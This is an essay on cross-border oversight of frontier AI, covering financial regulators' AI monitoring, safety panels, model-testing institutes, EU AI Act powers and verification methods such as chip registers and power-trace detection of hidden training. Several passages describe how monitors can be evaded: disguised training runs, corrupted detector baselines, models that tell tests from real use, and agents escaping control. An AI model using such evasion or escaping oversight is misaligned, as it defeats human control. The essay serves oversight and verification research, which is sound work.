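At a 2009 seminar alongside the IMF's annual meetings in Istanbul, Jean-Pierre Landau of the French central bank argued that leaders had to make an explicit "social choice" about when to intervene, GlobalCapital reported. Bursting a bubble too soon may harm a healthy economy, while waiting too long may allow another crisis like the one in 2008. Even with a model's estimate of the odds, leaders must still decide how much growth their country should give up to make a crisis less likely.

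The drawbacks of acting early are also much easier to see than the benefits. In *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009) note that homeowners like rising house prices and banks dislike holding more capital. According to GlobalCapital, Stephen Cecchetti, then chief economist at the Bank for International Settlements, thought warnings were "unlikely to be heeded" because acting on them stops people from getting rich.

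In Latvia, a good warning failed for more ordinary reasons. Before 2008, IMF staff saw that the country's economy was overheating and its banks were vulnerable, clearly warned the government, and set up a special group to watch the country. Then a new IMF policy made them concentrate on whether Latvia's exchange rate was wrong, which damaged relations with the government just before the crisis.

Ghosh and colleagues want each warning to explain how trouble would spread and what governments could do about it, including the drawbacks. The IMF's public warning of October 2026 did some of this. It highlighted a possible fall in the price of AI-related assets, a jump in government borrowing costs, and cyberattacks, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026). The IMF advised governments to limit borrowing in AI, private credit and other lending outside banks. Company profits were strong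 at the time, and the IMF had just raised its forecast for world growth, so a government that took this advice would have to restrain a boom before any sign of a crash.

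## Who monitors advanced AI across borders today?

No international body has a general right to inspect the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several organisations each monitor part of the field. Financial authorities ask banks how they use AI, panels of scientists summarise published research, and government institutes test models that companies agree to show them. The European Union has stronger legal powers over developers that offer their models in the EU. Outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally.

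### What financial authorities ask about AI

The FSB first assessed AI in 2017. It returned to the subject in 2024 and named four main vulnerabilities. Financial firms may depend on a few AI suppliers. Firms with similar models may all buy or sell at the same moment. AI helps criminals attack computer systems and gives them new kinds of system to attack. Firms may rely on models whose errors they cannot explain or catch.

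South Africa, which chaired the G20 in 2025, asked the FSB how authorities could monitor these problems. The FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It published the results that October in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). A large majority of the authorities collected data on how far financial firms had adopted AI, mostly through questionnaires. More than half of these were voluntary, so the firms that replied may not have been typical. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often.

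The FSB distinguishes direct indicators of AI adoption from proxies. A list of everything a bank uses AI for is a direct indicator. Patent applications, job advertisements and technology spending are proxies, which cost less to collect but reveal little about a bank's most important operations. The largest American banks applied for more than 1,400 AI-related patents in ten years, but a patent does not show whether the bank uses the invention. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, far more often than any financial supervisor does, but its survey covers the largest financial firms unevenly.

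Measuring the vulnerabilities themselves is harder than measuring adoption.

| Vulnerability | One indicator the FSB suggests | What authorities collected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on few suppliers | Number of critical AI services that rely on a single provider | Many asked about outside suppliers; only a few asked how critical the services were |
| Correlated markets | Number of firms that use the same pre-trained model | Very few collected anything |
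| Cyber risk | Number of AI-related attacks on financial firms | Many counted cyber incidents but had trouble separating out AI's part |
| Model risk | AI's share of all the models that firms use | Many asked how firms oversee their models and explain the results |

Correlated markets are the biggest gap in monitoring. No available indicator directly measures how trading models react to one another or how they behave together under stress. The FSB can offer only proxies, such as how many firms use the same model and how much freedom they give it to trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found links between ChatGPT outages and the volume of share trading, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors had come to rely on ChatGPT. A regulator worried about a crash would also need to know whether ChatGPT made them trade alike, which the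 study doesn't show.

Counting suppliers can understate how much firms depend on a few of them. Suppose ten banks buy fraud-detection software from ten different companies, and eight of those companies have built their products on the same AI model. A list of the banks' suppliers would show no concentration, yet one faulty update to the model could disable fraud checks at eight banks at once. Inconsistent definitions also make the counts less reliable. Some firms told supervisors that a model they had bought and modified was third-party, while others called it their own.

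Financial supervisors' powers over banks do not extend to most AI developers. The EU has partly closed this gap. Since 2025 its financial supervisors have been able to inspect technology companies that they designate as critical to finance. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

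The FSB also considered misaligned AI systems, whose aims or outputs differ from what their developers or users intended. It proposed no specific indicators for them because it found the methods for detecting them too immature.

### The FSB's warnings in 2026

In June 2026 the FSB asked for comments on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft list of 12 practices for financial firms. Four concern a firm's overall governance of AI, six concern the risks of developing and using it, and two concern cyber risk and outside suppliers. The FSB stressed that the list was neither an international standard nor a response to the newest risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help with those too. It published the final version on 15 October and called it a practical toolkit, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先*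 (2026).

By then frontier models had become the more urgent subject. On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had written to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that the most immediate concern about these models was their effect on cyber risk (FSB (2026)). He thought frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of that risk enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system (FSB (2026)). The economics matter because the expense of an attack protects many potential victims. If breaking into a bank takes a skilled team several months, criminals will choose a few rich targets. If AI can do most of that work for a few thousand dollars, small banks become worth attacking, and criminals can attack hundreds at once.

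Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for this by making sure they can rebuild their critical systems from "bare metal", or empty machines, in case attackers have corrupted everything else, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes his advice to plan for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". In June the FSB's members had discussed how fixing software flaws too hastily could spread trouble further, 日本時事新聞 reports.

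The chair also called on governments to support the safe release of AI models, arguing that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). But the FSB does not control the release of AI models, and few of the ministers and central bankers who received the letter do. The FSB promised only to consider what it could do within its mandate and expertise. In its October letter to the same group, it presented the finished practices and kept AI on its agenda for 2027 (Basar).

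The FSB is better placed to monitor the money that pays for AI. At its November meeting, members warned that companies were borrowing heavily to invest in AI and might default if their revenue disappointed. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion of it renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company would report $8 billion in sales, although none of that money came from outside customers. Supervisors can trace such deals through loans and company accounts, which they already know how to read.

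The FSB's study listed cyber risk as one of four vulnerabilities, and less than eleven months later the letter put it first. An authority that surveys its banks once a year would have received at most one new set of answers in that time. The FSB therefore learned of the change mainly from what AI developers and security agencies disclosed, and little from its own indicators. Terminology was also still unsettled, and in November the FSB had to explain in a note that some jurisdictions use terms such as "super intelligence" for what others call AI.

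### Scientists who assess the published evidence

Two panels of scientists try to establish what researchers know about advanced AI. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers. The United States supported the first edition, in 2025, but declined to back the second.

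The contributors review research on what AI models can do, what harm they might cause and how well protective measures work. They make no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the findings. They have no right to see unpublished company information. The 2026 edition describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the best evidence is in company records, the contributors cannot solve this problem by reviewing more papers.

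The United Nations has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and gave it 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Assembly voted on the appointments in February 2026, with 117 states in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel must summarise the evidence on AI every year, but it may not examine military uses.

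The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which governments discuss the panel's findings with companies and researchers. It scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue includes every UN member, among them China and many poorer countries that belong to few other AI bodies. It can't require a company to answer questions, and yearly meetings are too infrequent to serve as a warning system. Its main use is to give governments a common account of the facts, much as the UN's climate panel does.

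The two panels overlap a good deal, and Bengio is a member of both. A second opinion is useful on a subject this uncertain, but both panels have to work from the same public evidence.

### Institutes that test the models

Governments examine AI models more directly through specialised institutes. The United Kingdom set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Companies often let them do this before releasing a model.

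These tests have found real problems. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. An inspector with legal powers could hardly have got a faster result, but OpenAI wanted the help. The British and American institutes test such systems under voluntary agreements, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline.

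Ten members founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members run joint testing exercises. In one 2025 exercise, they tested AI agents in several languages, mainly to learn how the choice of method affects the results. This work is slow, but without it two institutes could test the same model, reach different conclusions, and be unable to tell whether the model or the test was responsible.

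The network does not pool its members' access. When a company shows the British institute an unreleased model, Kenya gains no right to see the results. China is not a member, although Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI is an American government body with an obvious interest in such a result, but researchers anywhere can download the same model and repeat the test. These tests cannot show how DeepSeek trained the model or what the company has not released.

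### News reports and company questionnaires

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, collects information about AI incidents, which are events where an AI system caused harm or took a serious unintended action. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches news stories from around the world and groups those that describe the same event. The FSB found that some financial authorities use public sources of this kind to follow AI-related cyber incidents. The OECD needs nobody's permission to collect these stories, but it can count only incidents that journalists have reported. A rise in the count may mean that AI is causing more harm or that newspapers are paying more attention to it. In 2025 the OECD also proposed a common format for reports, so that different countries' records would at least contain the same kinds of information.

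The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process code after the city that hosted that year's summit. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a detailed questionnaire about how they apply the code, including how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

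The OECD publishes companies' answers without auditing them, so in the terms used for nuclear material they are declarations without verification. They are still useful, because a company that has publicly described its testing will find it awkward to abandon that testing quietly, and researchers can compare answers from year to year. Answering is voluntary, and the companies with the weakest precautions have the least reason to do so.

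### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives EU officials legal powers over the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". The term, which has a different meaning in finance, refers here to the risk that a model could do large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society as it spreads through other products. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will.

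Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can alert the AI Office if they suspect a model is dangerous.

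Most of the leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the law. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the law requires. It must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

The European Commission's oversight is the nearest thing to an international inspectorate for AI. Most of the companies it covers are American, and a few are Chinese, so EU officials can ask developers questions that their own governments may not have asked. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and nobody yet knows how it will use them against a large foreign company. It must also keep trade secrets confidential, so other governments do not automatically learn what it finds.

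The EU's power depends on access to the European market. A developer that dislikes the rules can keep a model out of the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. Someone elsewhere could still use that model to carry out a cyberattack that harms people in Europe.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, but no body watches both countries' developers equally. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has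 a new front* (2026).

A channel between governments lets one ask another whether an attack on its hospitals or power stations was deliberate or came from an AI agent that nobody was controlling. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But if a company hasn't noticed that one of its agents has escaped its control, or has noticed and kept quiet, its government will have nothing to report.

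Earlier channels between the United States and China have also failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel is too new to have a track record, and its value will depend on whether officials use it for small incidents before a serious one happens.

### How much depends on unpublished material

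The best recent evidence of what outsiders miss comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026, it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined the AI developer's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It put less trust in Anthropic's training methods and protective measures. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

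METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who had read only the published report would therefore have had good reason to trust the monitoring more than METR did. The scientists who write for governments, and the officials who read companies' answers to the G7 questionnaire, usually have only the public evidence too.

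Anthropic may have had sound reasons for withholding the examples, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. The company also let METR, an outside critic, see the material and publish an unflattering opinion. But METR had this access because Anthropic granted it, and other readers cannot check METR's judgement without the examples. Another developer could refuse any review or choose a more sympathetic reviewer.

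METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, each more capable model needs a new assessment. IAEA inspectors face a similar problem with a country that cannot separate plutonium, but building a reprocessing plant takes years, while a developer may produce a much stronger model within months.

### Models that never leave the company

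Developers use new models internally before releasing them, often to write software and to help with research on the next model. Some models may never go on sale. Unreleased models can still do harm, because an AI agent inside a company may have access to the company's computers, its secrets and the internet, and thieves could steal the model.

The EU can learn that such a model exists, because the duty to notify can begin before training has finished. Most of the law's other duties are written for models that the company will put on the European market. Companies that signed the code of practice have also promised to assess risks during development, but a developer that kept a model only for internal research might argue that much of the law did not apply to it.

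The most direct rule on internal use is a California law in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The company writes both the assessment and the summary. California has no duty to share the summaries with other countries, so a government abroad might learn of a dangerous internal model only from the company, an employee or the harm it causes.

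| Subject | Who can see it | By what right | What they can do | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' use of AI | National supervisors, who share some findings through the FSB | National financial law | Order changes at a bank; the FSB can only advise | Shared models behind different suppliers; AI's effect on markets |
| Published research | International AI Safety Report; UN panel | None needed | Inform governments | Unpublished results; for the UN panel, also military uses |
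| Unreleased models offered for testing | National institutes | Usually agreement with the company | Report flaws and advise | Models that companies do not offer |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with enough computing power | None needed, since the model is public | Test it and publish the results | How the developer trained it |
| Models on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | EU law | Demand information, order changes, impose fines | Models kept out of the EU, in most cases |
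| AI incidents in the news | OECD | None needed | Count and classify them | Incidents that no journalist reports |
| Developers' precautions | OECD, for the G7 | Voluntary answers | Publish and compare them | Whether the answers are true |
| Incidents shared between the US and China | The two governments | Political agreement | Ask, warn and explain | Whatever either side does not know or withholds |
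| Models used only inside companies | The company and any reviewers it invites; in part, the EU and California | Permission, or limited legal duties to report | Reviewers can publish an opinion if the company allows it | Most of what the models can do and how staff use them |

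## What could inspectors measure in AI?

Inspectors could count advanced chips and visit large data centres using methods that mostly exist already, but they cannot yet check what thousands of chips are computing. Most rules start from training compute, which each year becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do.

Each part of nuclear safeguards has a possible counterpart in AI. A limit on training compute would correspond to the significant quantity, and a register of chips to the inventory of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors would visit data centres. Satellites and power meters would help find undeclared ones, and tests would show what finished models can do. According to Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, an AI inspection agency would need enough access to know where the biggest data centres are, check that no chips or models had left them secretly,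 and audit the AI systems inside.

### Training compute as a threshold

A regulator can estimate training compute before a run begins, from the number of chips and the planned time, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. This is the main reason laws use compute, although governments worry about abilities. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and an American reporting rule started at 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures.

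Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives:

Chip-days = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

A developer could complete this training run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kW for each chip of this class, so the data centre would draw about 29 MW continuously. Such a run leaves many traces, including a very large chip order, a new grid connection and a big cooling plant, but none of these shows what the model is for or how capable it will be.

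A developer could be less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer. With 9,000 chips, the same run takes about 320 days and needs only 9 MW. Some proposed treaties therefore also limit how fast a cluster of chips may work. Koopmanschap and Barten list two such limits, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second. The 29,000 chips in the example have a top speed of 2.9 × 10¹⁹, so they would exceed the first limit but not the second.

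### How the threshold ages

Better methods let developers train an equally good model with fewer operations. If we assume methods become three times more efficient each year, the same result needs a ninth of the compute after two years. The table applies that rate to the example and keeps the chips the same.

| Years later | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
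| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 9.6 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.2 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.1 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.36 MW |

Soon after the second year, the run would fall below even the EU's threshold. If chips also doubled in speed every two years without using more power, the run would need only 1,600 of them in year two. Slower progress in methods would only postpone the problem. If methods improved by 50 per cent a year, the fall to a ninth would take about five and a half years.

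People disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold because they want it to serve different purposes. Ansari reports that the compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a law meant for only the few most advanced models must raise its threshold regularly. One group of researchers has recommended 10²⁶ for the EU. A treaty meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach must instead lower its threshold as the compute needed for that ability falls.

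### A register of chips

A register would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Inspectors could then count chips one by one, as nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies, and owners would have to explain any missing chips.

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms supply their high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Each type of controlled nuclear equipment, by contrast, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield thinks a chip register could begin with reports from just six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC. None of the six is from mainland China, so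 their reports would miss chips that Chinese companies make there.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs like the one in the example. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

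Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Imagine that a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 29,000 to an undeclared site. If inspectors check about 100 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. In the earlier example of a plutonium store, the same confidence required checking more than half the drums. A small sample is enough here because frontier training needs so many chips. Inspectors would need a larger sample as the threshold ages. By year two, the country would have to move only 3,200 chips, and inspectors would need about 930 checks.

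Inspectors could do some checks remotely. To estimate a chip's location, a server sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method can show that a chip has left the region where it should be, but not which building it is in.

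### Inside the data centre

At a data centre, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. Ansari considers such visits possible today. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, so that they learn as little as possible about a company's methods. Companies have blocked inspections to protect trade secrets before. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing them.

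Inspectors could count chips to find out what a data centre is capable of, but they would need records to find out what it did. In one scheme, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training and records which data it used. Inspectors choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches. Repeating 1 per cent of the example run would take 1,000 chips 29 days. A match would confirm that the declared run took place, but it would not show what else the operator did.

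To rule out a second, secret run, inspectors would have to account for all the chips' working time, much as they draw up a material balance for plutonium. As at large nuclear plants, a small percentage error matters because the total is so large. At 40 per cent of top speed, 100,000 chips do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so an error of 8 per cent could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations. The 40 per cent figure is also hard to verify from outside. An operator that reported 30 per cent and achieved 40 would leave a quarter of its work out of the account.

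Counters inside the chips would help a great deal. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and someone determined to cheat could defeat them. Ansari quotes an estimate that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into use in enough data centres. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be impossible to break, as long as inspectors can see afterwards that someone has interfered, as they can with an IAEA seal.

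### Looking from outside

Satellites can recognise a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site that draws 10 MW needs rows of cooling towers or big water chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW the equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the data centre fits into a 12-metre container. In the one open study on which Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. One small study cannot fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better.

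Electricity records have a similar weakness. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. A load of 29 MW would make a building worth inspecting, but inspectors would still have to visit it to find out what it was used for.

These figures all apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government does try to hide data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the example run. They divide verification into following new chips, watching declared sites and finding hidden ones, and they expect finding hidden sites to fail first as thresholds drop. Without that ability, inspectors would monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

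### Testing the models

Tests measure a model's abilities directly, which is closer to what governments want to know. Belfield suggests testing during training as well as afterwards, to catch dangerous abilities before the developer finishes the model. Tests also stay useful as methods improve, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous however little compute went into it.

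Inspectors can test only the models they know about, and a result applies only to the version they saw with the tools it had. The same model may do much more once it has a web browser, memory and permission to run programs. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the tested model is the one in use. They could compare digital fingerprints of the two files, if the company let them see both. Compute thresholds and chip registers would help inspectors identify which developers to ask about their models.

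### What researchers have demonstrated

Most of these methods were still ideas in mid-2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concluded that the "vast majority" of the approaches it covered would need years of research and development before they could be used. A month later, the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposed six layers of verification, so that one layer might catch what another missed. Some work inside the chips, some outside them, and some through people, including whistleblowers.

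Since then, researchers have shown that one of the outside methods works on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. During training, a chip repeatedly updates the model's parameters. This step leaves a recognisable pattern in the current and doesn't occur when the model is only answering questions. A computer program distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

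They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing the program on each disguise after it had been trained on examples of the others. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth in only 48 to 88 per cent of cases, but an additional check raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, so a cheat would need more chips or more time, and either would make discovery more likely.

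Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a program only on permitted work and had it raise an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In a day-long trial, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. Its weak point is the reference recording that inspectors make at the start. If they leave out a permitted task, the alarm goes off almost constantly and they notice the mistake, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the program can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

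Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Scale may be the bigger obstacle. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 a day. One false alarm is too few to establish the true rate, however. Inspectors could also look for alarms on thousands of chips at once, since a large training run uses them together, but nobody has demonstrated this on a working cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre, but uses simulated power data because real measurements were not available.

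| Method | How far it had got by late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time |
| Satellite search | Works in open research above about 10 MW | Smaller sites and hidden ones |
| Chip register | Needs engineering but no new science | Chips that companies have already sold |
| Recognising training from a chip's current | Demonstrated on one chip | Whole clusters, and operators who adapt |
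| Recognising training from a data centre's power | Tested on simulated data | Real measurements |
| Recording a cluster's network traffic | Outline design | A working device |
| Secure counters in chips, and proofs of training | Needs more research | Prototypes that withstand a hostile government |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for monitoring network traffic. A device at the edge of a cluster would record everything that enters and leaves, in a form that both the operator and the inspectors can trust, so that it can be checked later. Ansari points out that the methods a treaty would need most are among the least developed, though the experiments with electrical current have advanced one of them.

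### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Stealing plutonium leaves less in the store, but a trained AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and no inventory will show a loss. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even inspectors who had followed every step of a training run would not know how many copies existed. However, running a powerful model for many users takes a lot of chips, so a register of chips would give inspectors some idea of who could use a stolen copy on a large scale.

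Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the paper on hardware, illustrates this with an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass. With enough extra computing at the time of use, 10²⁴ training operations might be enough, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold. None of the compute thresholds Ansari examined covers computing after training. Developers can also improve a smaller model cheaply by building on an existing one.

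Monitoring the use of models would partly fill this gap. Ansari assessed 20 ways to do it and found that cloud companies and AI developers already use the technology behind 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable government that runs the model on its own computers. Watching what people ask a model also intrudes on their privacy far more than counting chips does.

There is also no agreed amount of compute above which AI is considered dangerous. The IAEA can use the physics of a bomb to justify its "significant quantity" of plutonium, which is 8 kg. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits on training that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An equally wide range for plutonium would run from 8 kg to 8 tonnes. In the example above, where methods become three times more efficient each year, a thousandfold difference equals just over six years of progress.

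*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because it is worth learning which nuclear policies would not work for AI and why. That is a good reason for researchers to study the comparison, but a weaker one for governments to copy the IAEA's structure.

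### Three objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Public figures including the UN secretary-general suggested an international agency for AI in mid-2023, and critics responded within weeks. Belfield sorts their criticisms into three groups and answers each.

Some critics argue that states do not agree on the danger. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, writes that states act together only when they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Stewart thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Belfield replies that the main powers already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce the missing evidence, but concedes that scientists have no consensus about future models. Tests have since given governments firmer evidence about some dangers,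 but the thousandfold spread in proposed limits suggests that states are still far from agreeing on what an inspector should enforce.

Another objection is that software is intangible, so inspectors have nothing to inspect. Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of equipment and electricity, and compares it to enriching uranium in centrifuges. The worked example supports this, since 29,000 chips and 29 MW are hard to overlook. But this argument applies only to training, and only while training stays this large. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if methods improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training over many distant sites. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though such models are small by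 current standards.

The last of the three is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield says most assessments find it "remarkably successful" at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Belfield's source for this is Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions*, which notes that it did not always assess how effective its models had been. The IAEA's record in Iraq, North Korea and Iran is better evidence, and it is mixed. Inspectors did best where they could take their own samples, and methods for doing the equivalent inside a data centre still need research.

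Other critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that treating AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Rules for medical or financial AI are easier to write, but they would not help one government find out whether another was secretly training a model for cyberattacks.

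### Advisory missions as another model

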